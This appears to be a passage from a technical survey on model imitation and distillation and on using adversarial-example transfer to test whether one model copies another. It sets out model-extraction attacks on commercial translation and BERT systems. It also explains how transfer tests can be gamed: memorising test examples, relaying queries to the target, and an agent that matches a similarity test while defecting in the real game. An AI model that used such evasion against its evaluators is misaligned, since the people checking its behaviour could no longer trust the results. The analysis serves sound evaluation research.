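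Text changes the attack as well. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot make a token slightly different, so the perturbation budget becomes the number of tokens changed, and somebody has to judge whether the true answer is still the same. The gradient remains useful because the model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, replace a token with the one whose embedding e′ gives the lowest value of

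e′ · ∇L

Here L is a loss that falls as the output approaches what the attacker wants, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the embedding of the original token. If the gradient is (2, −1), a token with embedding (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 and one with embedding (−0.3, 0.4) scores −1, so the attacker prefers the second. The formula is only a rough guide because replacing a token changes the embedding by more than a small step. Wallace and colleagues therefore try the 50 best candidates on the model itself.

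Outputs are also harder to compare. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, but a translation can be wrong in many ways, so each experiment has to define what counts as a successful attack.

### Early imitators of translators and text classifiers

Wallace and colleagues attacked commercial translation systems as they stood in April 2020, so their experiments are now dated. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to each system and used the German translations that came back to train an imitator with no pretraining. The imitator was a large Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They measured quality in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of words it shares with a reference translation. Using the target's output as the reference shows how closely the imitator agrees with the target.

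| Target | BLEU of target | BLEU of imitator | BLEU between the two | Transfer from imitator to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 65.6 | 22% |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 67.7 | 12% |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 69.0 | 23% |

The last column covers an attack that tries to turn one word of the translation into its opposite, and it counts only attacks that worked on the imitator. An attack transferred only if the target produced the chosen wrong word, so the column measures same-mistake transfer. In another example, changing 100°F to 102°F in an English sentence led Google's system to give the temperature as 22°C. The imitators translated almost as well as their targets, yet more than three quarters of the attacks that worked on an imitator failed on its target.

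Wallace and colleagues also attacked an independent model, and 8.8% of those attacks transferred to Google, which they describe as about half the imitator's rate. They do not name the attack, but the description fits a second one, which garbles a sentence without changing its translation and transferred from the imitator 17.5% of the time. If so, the imitator's rate would be about 9 percentage points higher than the independent model's, a gap similar to what Ojha and colleagues found for some distilled image classifiers. The comparison is unusually well controlled, because the imitator and the independent model were both large Transformers trained on the same English sentences, and only the German differed. But it rests on 200 sentences and a single independent model.

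Their tests on their own smaller models suggest that imitators can reach this agreement through different computations. Two Transformers trained on the same data from different random seeds scored 62.1 BLEU against each other. A Transformer trained as an imitator scored 69.7 against its target, whether the target was another Transformer or a convolutional network. Convolutional networks and Transformers combine the words of a sentence through different operations, so the Transformer that imitated a convolutional network must have matched its translations without going through the same steps.

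A year later, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, copied text classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language model that anyone can download. This experiment is also dated, but it is closer to current practice because the target and the imitator both started from pretrained weights. One target sorted news articles by topic with 94.5% accuracy, and its imitator reached 90.5%. The researchers then misspelled the words that most affected the imitator's predictions, and the target misclassified 47.5% of the altered articles.

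He and colleagues report no independently trained classifier as a baseline. They compare their attack with three others that don't use gradients, and those did less well. But the rates for those three also changed with the number of queries used to train the imitator, which suggests that they used the imitator to make those examples too. If so, the comparison shows that gradients help the attacker, but it doesn't test whether imitation helps.

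In a more revealing test, He and colleagues kept BERT-base as the imitator but built the targets on other pretrained models. The imitator's accuracy stayed between 89.3% and 90.5%, but transfer fell from 47.5% to 36.4% when the target was RoBERTa-base, which has nearly the same architecture as BERT-base but different pretraining. With RoBERTa-large, transfer was 27.7%. Part of the original transfer may therefore have come from shared pretraining, as it did between the deepfake detectors. Transfer may also have fallen because RoBERTa copes better with misspellings, and the two explanations can't be separated without independent models.

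### Training on answers can change representations

None of these experiments looked inside the imitator. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, did so for current kinds of language model. They gave two models the same 10,000 ordinary prompts and recorded each model's activations at the last token of each prompt, four fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in that model. If G is the full list of such pairs for one model and G′ the list for the other, the nearest-neighbour overlap is

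|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

which is the number of pairs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the models share a of the 100 neighbours for an average prompt, the overlap is a/(200 − a). Unrelated lists would share about one neighbour in 100, for an overlap of about 0.005. Like centred kernel alignment, the measure ignores rotations of a model's activations.

Angell and colleagues then trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 ordinary instructions, mixed with some of the student's own earlier answers. With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per prompt to about 59. In two other pairs of models from different families, it rose by between 0.10 and 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. Failures shared by the student and teacher also became more frequent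 as the overlap rose.

This is better evidence than a transfer rate that copying answers can change a model's internals, because the student was trained only on text and its activations still moved towards the teacher's. But it doesn't show that the student copied the teacher's computation. Late-layer activations at a prompt's last token presumably reflect what the model is about to write, so two models that learn to write similar answers may group prompts similarly even if they compute those answers differently. The 10,000 prompts also come from the same collection as the 52,000 instructions, so the student had probably been trained on the prompts used to compare it with the teacher. A useful control would be to train the student on a third model's answers and check whether its overlap with the original teacher rises less.

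Distillation within one model family had almost no effect on the overlap. Angell and colleagues think that the models' capacity limits how far training can align them, and note that smaller members of a family are often distilled from larger ones or trained on the same data. An imitator from the target's own family could therefore have a high overlap with the target even if the answers it was trained on contributed little.

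Two models can also have a high similarity score when one lacks a mechanism that the other has. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer imitator that began as a copy of every other GPT-2 layer. The centred kernel alignment between the two models averaged 0.92 at matching depths. They then examined two circuits, small sets of components that researchers had already shown to perform particular tasks in GPT-2.

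The first circuit completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is Anna. GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one 94.8% of the time. DistilGPT-2 did so only 35.2% of the time, worse than guessing, and none of its components performed the function of the GPT-2 components it lacked. The second circuit completes phrases such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. DistilGPT-2 was 87.3% accurate on these, against 94.0% for GPT-2. A component in DistilGPT-2's layer 4 attended to the words of the prompt in nearly the same way as the corresponding component in GPT-2's layer 9 (correlation 0.945).

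So an imitator can keep one of its target's mechanisms in a new place and lose another entirely. But DistilGPT-2 inherited weights from GPT-2 as well as being trained on its outputs. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not compare it with a six-layer model trained without GPT-2's weights or outputs, which might have developed the same year-comparing component. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) treats matching a teacher's circuits as a separate training goal, on the grounds that a student trained only on outputs has to work out how to do the task.

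### Style without knowledge

Imitators can also resemble their targets in ways that are easy to notice but fairly shallow. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained several open models on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The imitators also picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without this training did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, asked a second time, gave a list 83% of the time.

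Their knowledge did not improve in the same way. On a test of factual questions, the larger LLaMA model scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions of the same type as those in the test raised the score to 27. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a language model gets most of its ability from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it has already learned.

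These imitators did not even match their target's answers outside the subjects they had trained on, so there is little reason to think they had copied how it produced those answers. Someone who tested only tone and layout would have concluded that they had. Transfer could be misleading in the same way, because an attack that exploits a habit of style might work on both models even if they have learned different facts and reason differently.

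The earlier pessimism about imitators' abilities is out of date. *TraceForge* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, passed reasoning abilities to smaller models through curated examples of reasoning. A written chain of reasoning gives a student model much more to copy than an answer alone, but the student can reproduce the written steps without sharing the activations that produced them.

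### Traits and shared starting weights

Subliminal learning is the clearest case of a model's outputs carrying something internal to it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it write data that never mentioned animals, such as sequences of numbers. Students trained on this data acquired the preference only if they had started from the same weights as the teacher.

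Cloud and colleagues also proved that with shared starting weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average. For a squared-error loss, the reason fits in a few lines. Suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. For some input, let J be the table of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, so a student that tries to match them takes a step in the direction JᵀJΔ. The part of this step that lies along the teacher's own change has the sign of

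Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its table of derivatives is different.

In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) used small networks with ten outputs for the MNIST digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. The student still classified 54.3% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance, though its digit outputs were never trained. When the teacher trained with larger steps and moved too far from the shared starting point, it was still 94.8% accurate, but its student's accuracy fell to 10.4%. When Chauhan and Shah varied how far apart the two networks started, the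 student's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the similarity of the networks' activations.

Here the student's internal representations have come to match its teacher's, so the two agree even on inputs and outputs that were never part of the student's training. The argument from transfer infers this kind of match from such agreement. But the inference works here only because the experimenter gave both networks the same starting weights. An attacker who trains a substitute from scratch does not have the target's starting weights.

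Later work shows that the starting weights make a large difference without being strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of a small language model, Pythia-160M, that differed in the random weights from which pretraining began or in the order of the pretraining text. They trained students on numbers written by teachers with a favourite animal, and counted how many students named the animal with a higher probability than every control student:

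| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial random weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that had been told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few per cent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a teacher's skill at counting letters passed to a student with the same base model, raising the student's score by up to 32.5 percentage points. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although training that model directly on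 the task raised its score to 80.9%.

Even when a trait passes from teacher to student, matching weights may not be the reason. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number appeared. These produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Much of the signal was apparently a simple pattern in the data. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text, those that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage.

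### Errors that distilled models inherit

The traits in these experiments are mostly harmless preferences, whereas transfer concerns mistakes. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether students copy a teacher's errors. They trained teachers to end a list one item too early in about 20% of their outputs, an error the students almost never made. Each student then wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, using one of two training objectives. Forward KL moves the student towards the tokens the teacher would have chosen, while reverse KL adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the student chose, according to the probability the teacher gives them.

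After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points. Reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05. If the student makes the error with probability p and the teacher with probability q, the initial push towards the error is proportional to

forward KL: 2(q − p)
reverse KL: 2p(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

where logit p is log(p/(1 − p)). With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the first is about 0.4 and the second about 0.008. A student that hardly ever makes the error gets almost no chance to learn it from its own answers. Li and colleagues found that their formula predicts which objective passes the error on but not how fast. Some reverse-KL students acquired the error with longer training, and some students that already made it in as few as 0.11% of their outputs picked it up within the 42 steps.

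Both objectives favour a student that matches the teacher exactly, and the students had the same teacher and starting weights. Even so, whether they shared the teacher's error after a short training run depended on the objective and on how they behaved beforehand. The absence of a shared error is therefore poor evidence that a model is independent. A test can also miss an inherited error. Evaluators often have a model choose its most likely token at every step. A Qwen3 student tested this way looked almost perfect, although it ended lists early in a fifth of its sampled answers.

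The finding that imitators copy style but not knowledge also depends on the training objective. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a student trained with reverse KL followed its teacher's step-by-step format without error but filled in wrong numbers, such as 0135 for 8135. A student trained with forward KL from the same teacher learned the correct numbers.

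Two language models can make the same mistake for reasons other than imitation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test and found that, on an average question, 87% of the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were more accurate. In one set of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them. Agreement this high is a good reason to ask how the two models were made, but it cannot show whether one was copied from the other or both came from the same ancestor.

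## When transfer can be trained up or down

Most of the models discussed so far were made by people who had no reason to care about transfer rates. Someone who has copied a model without permission would want the copy to transfer no better than an independent model, while someone selling an imitator as a faithful copy would want a high rate. Both can train for the result they want, and the test that Lukas and colleagues designed has already failed to detect an imitator trained on adversarial examples. A transfer rate's value as evidence therefore depends on how easily someone can change the rate without making the model perform worse.

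### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Adversarial training takes the least compute when a one-step attack generates the training examples. But the attack uses the model's own gradient, so training can reduce the loss on these examples in two ways. The model can become resistant to every perturbation within the budget, or its gradient can stop pointing toward effective perturbations, which weakens the attack. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking, which *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* had described in digit classifiers.

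An invented model with a single input x shows how this affects transfer. Suppose x = 1 belongs to class +1, and an attacker can move x by 1.5 without changing its true class. An ordinary model answers with the sign of x. A masked model answers with the sign of

x + max(0, 0.2 − 2|x − 0.95|)

The second term adds a small bump between 0.85 and 1.05. Since x is already positive there, the two models give the same class for every input. But at x = 1, the masked model's score rises as x falls, so a one-step attack on it moves x up to 2.5, which both models classify correctly. The same attack on the ordinary model moves x down to −0.5, which both models misclassify. Over all attempts, the transfer rate is 100% from the ordinary model to the masked one and 0% in the other direction, even though their classifications are identical.

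Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found the same problem in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that some of the same researchers had earlier trained on one-step attacks. They allowed changes of up to 16/256 per pixel and measured how often the ordinary and adversarially trained versions made mistakes:

| Images | Ordinary version | Adversarially trained version |
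|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One-step attack on the model itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One-step attack on another network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one-step attack on the model itself | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The adversarially trained version made more mistakes on examples from another network than on examples made with its own gradient. A small random step before the attack exposed the weakness. In the invented example, a random step of 0.2 in either direction moves x off the bump, and a gradient step of 1.3 then fools the masked model. The gradients of the trained Inception v3 had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary version, so the problem was their direction rather than their size.

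Training of this kind lowered transfer in both directions without raising the error rate on unaltered images. Inception v4 had an error rate of 31.1% on examples made on the adversarially trained version, compared with 39.2% on those made on the ordinary version. Masking can explain that drop. But the trained version also made fewer mistakes on examples made on Inception v4, which masking cannot explain because that attack never used the trained version's gradient, so some of the resistance was real.

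Tramèr and colleagues increased this resistance by also training on adversarial examples from other, fixed networks, because the model could not weaken those examples as it trained. They then tested an Inception ResNet v2 trained this way on attacks from networks it had not seen in training. Its highest error rate was 27.0%, compared with 44.4% for an ordinary version, while its error rate on unaltered images rose only from 19.6% to 20.2%. It was still vulnerable to stronger attacks that used its own gradients, so a model can resist transferred attacks and still have many adversarial examples.

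### Networks trained to fail on different inputs

An ensemble averages the answers of several networks, which gives little protection if one perturbation fools them all. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, set out to give the members different weaknesses. They began with ordinary ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 and continued as follows:

1. Pick two training images, such as a ship and a cat.
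2. Perturb the ship until one network's activations, at a randomly chosen layer, resemble those the cat produces.
3. Train the other networks to label the altered image "ship".
4. Repeat with each network in turn supplying the altered images.

If x is the cat, x_s the ship and fⱼ the activations of network j at the chosen layer, the second step looks for the image z that minimises

‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖², with no pixel of z more than ε from x_s

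The other networks learn to ignore the patterns that mislead network j, but each can still rely on fragile patterns of its own, which helps it stay accurate. An ensemble of three networks trained this way was 91.3% accurate, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary ensemble and 77.2% for an adversarially trained one.

With pixel changes of up to 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one of the three networks also fooled another. In an ensemble trained by an earlier method for reducing transfer, the rate was 60% to 70%. But an attacker with full access to the new ensemble could still reduce its accuracy to 2.2%. The new method also failed, for unexplained reasons, in one five-network ensemble, where 79% of the examples made on one member fooled another.

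*TRS* (2021) gives a theory of when such training should work. Consider a targeted attack on two networks F and G that both classify the original image correctly. The probability that both then give the attacker's chosen class is at most

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² ]

provided that the denominator is positive. Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the networks' average losses on unaltered images, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either network gives the chosen wrong class on any of them. B is the greatest length of an input gradient, S is the highest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients, and β limits how quickly a gradient can change from one input to the next.

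Suppose the average losses are 0.05 each, ℓ is 5, ε and B are both 1, and β is 0.5. If the gradients can point the same way (S = 1), the bound is 0.1/2.5, or 4%. If they are at right angles (S = 0), it falls only to 3.6%. With the gradients still at right angles, raising β to 3 raises the bound to 34%. Two networks can have unrelated gradients at an image and still share a weakness a little further away, unless their gradients change slowly. For real networks, a single ambiguous image can make ℓ too small for the bound to apply.

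*TRS* therefore trains networks to have dissimilar gradients and also keeps those gradients small in a neighbourhood of each image. Its experiments attacked several ensembles with examples made on separate, ordinary ensembles. There were 18 attempts per image, and an image counted as correctly classified only if all of them failed:

| Ensemble | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, changes up to 0.3 | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, changes up to 0.03 |
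|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5% | 0.0% | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| Method of Yang and colleagues | 98.7% | 94.2% | 91.9% | 49.8% |
| *TRS* | 98.6% | 95.5% | 86.7% | 65.8% |

On MNIST, both methods removed most of the transfer while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell more, especially with *TRS*.

The networks within each of these ensembles had the same architecture and training data, so a low transfer rate is poor evidence that two models have separate origins. None of the experiments trained an imitator to avoid its target's weaknesses. A copier could try this by training one imitator to stand in for the target, then training a second to fail on different inputs from the first. Success would depend on how closely the stand-in shared the target's weaknesses.

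A copier could also train the model to reject perturbed images. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, added a "NULL" class to a classifier and trained it to assign perturbed images to that class. They report that the classifier resisted transferred attacks and stayed accurate on clean images. In a test for copying, a NULL answer would never match the target's mistake, however much the classifier had learned from the target.

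### Memorising the target's mistakes

Raising a transfer rate can be much easier. Suppose an evaluator always uses the same 100 adversarial examples and counts how often a model repeats the target's wrong answers. Anyone who obtains the examples can add them to a training set, labelled with those answers. Networks can memorise far more than this, as Nakkiran's experiment with wrong labels showed. An independent model could therefore get a perfect score without learning anything else from the target.

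Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on another network's adversarial examples, and it learned patterns that helped it classify ordinary photographs. An imitator trained on enough of the target's mistakes might similarly learn the patterns behind them, and then repeat other mistakes that weren't in its training data.

Testing on new examples can distinguish the two cases. Suppose independent models repeat the target's mistake on 42% of new examples, as they did in one of the tests by Lukas and colleagues. A model that has only memorised the list should score 100% on the old examples and about 42% on new ones. If half the examples in a test are old, it will score about 71%, which could be mistaken for partial imitation.

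### Fresh, secret and adaptive tests

To rule out memorisation, the evaluator has to make the examples after the model's weights are fixed. Fresh examples help less against someone who has trained the model on the same kind of attack. Yang and colleagues measured low transfer rates on test images, and Tramèr and colleagues generated their attacks using networks that had played no part in training. In both cases the resistance carried over to new examples.

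Keeping the examples secret stops a copier from training on them before the test. Once the test begins, whoever runs the suspect model sees every query, so the evaluator needs new examples for the next test. Secrecy also does not ensure that the suspect model answers the queries. Its operator could forward them to the target and return the target's answers, which would produce a perfect match without any imitation.

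In an adaptive test, the evaluator uses earlier answers to choose the next inputs. This helps expose defences that work only against some attacks. If a one-step attack fails, for example, the evaluator can try a random first step or make the examples on a different network. In a 2017 competition that Tramèr and colleagues describe, the winning defence classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under some of the attacks.

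An evaluator who keeps searching will eventually find examples that fool almost any model, including independent ones. The evaluator therefore has to run the same search on independent models, with the same number of attempts, before treating success against the imitator as evidence of copying.

All of these tests also share a statistical limit. Suppose a model matches the target on 300 fresh examples in a row. If it differed from the target on 1% of such examples, it would have only a 5% chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate of disagreement is probably below 1% for examples made in the same way. The rate could be higher for other kinds of input, which matters most when someone uses the score to predict behaviour in a new situation.

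### Cooperating with a similar agent

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies cooperation between similar agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player receives G if the other player cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. With G = 3, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent's designer chooses its policy before the game.

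In the simplest version, the policy is a threshold θ, and the agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than θ. It observes

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z

where Z is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose the first designer lowers one threshold to 1 − Δ, with Δ no greater than 0.5, to make that agent defect more often. The first agent now cooperates with probability 1 − 2Δ. But the second agent also observes a greater difference, and cooperates with probability 1 − Δ. The first agent's expected payoff is

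3(1 − Δ) + 2Δ = 3 − Δ

which is less than the 3 it would have received without the change. Cooperation is stable here because a designer cannot make an agent defect more without also making it look more different.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* measures the difference between two neural-network policies as the average distance between their outputs on inputs drawn from a test distribution, again with noise added. Researchers first trained the networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents, then trained each network to do as well as possible against the other. In 26 of 28 runs, the networks ended up partially cooperating. Without the first stage, they generally ended up defecting.

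Now replace this measure with a transfer score. The target cooperates if the other agent repeats its wrong answers on at least 90 of 100 fresh adversarial images. The other agent is an imitator that matches the target on all 100, and its designer can add a rule that makes it defect in the real game:

| Imitator in the real game | Transfer score | Target's move | Imitator's payoff | Target's payoff |
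|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 100 | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Defects | 100 | Cooperates | 4 | 0 |

The added rule raises the imitator's payoff from 3 to 4 and leaves its score unchanged. As in the two-coordinate example, agreement on the tested inputs does not guarantee agreement on others. If the target's designer adds the same rule, both agents defect and get 1 each. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* shows that two agents always defect in every equilibrium if they can see only each other's tags, which are visible labels unconnected to their policies. A transfer score is no better than a tag if a designer can change how an agent plays without changing its score.

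One reply is that a costly and varied test would leave less room for such a rule. Some of the test inputs could be decisions that the imitator cannot tell apart from the real game, so that an imitator built to defect in the game would also defect in the test. Let c be the chance that this exposes it, in which case both agents defect and get 1. Its expected payoff is then

4(1 − c) + c = 4 − 3c

This is less than 3 if c is greater than one third. If each test input has a 1% chance of being such a decision, and one mismatch is enough to fail, 41 inputs make defection unprofitable. If a lone defector received 10 instead of 4, making defection unprofitable would take 150 inputs.

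A test this strict would also reject many honest imitators. An imitator that differed from the target by accident on 1% of inputs would fail the 41-input test about a third of the time. Allowing ten mismatches in every 100 inputs would fix this, but the imitator that defects would then almost always pass too.

The reply also assumes that the imitator cannot recognise the real game. A test made up entirely of perturbed images would not satisfy this assumption, because the classifier that Hosseini and colleagues built could learn to treat such images differently from clean ones. Passing a demanding test may require a lot of work to build an imitator that matches the target on a wide range of inputs, but adding an exception for a recognisable game may then take very little. And if the designer can alter or replace the agent after the test, even a perfect score is weak evidence about the agent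 that will play.
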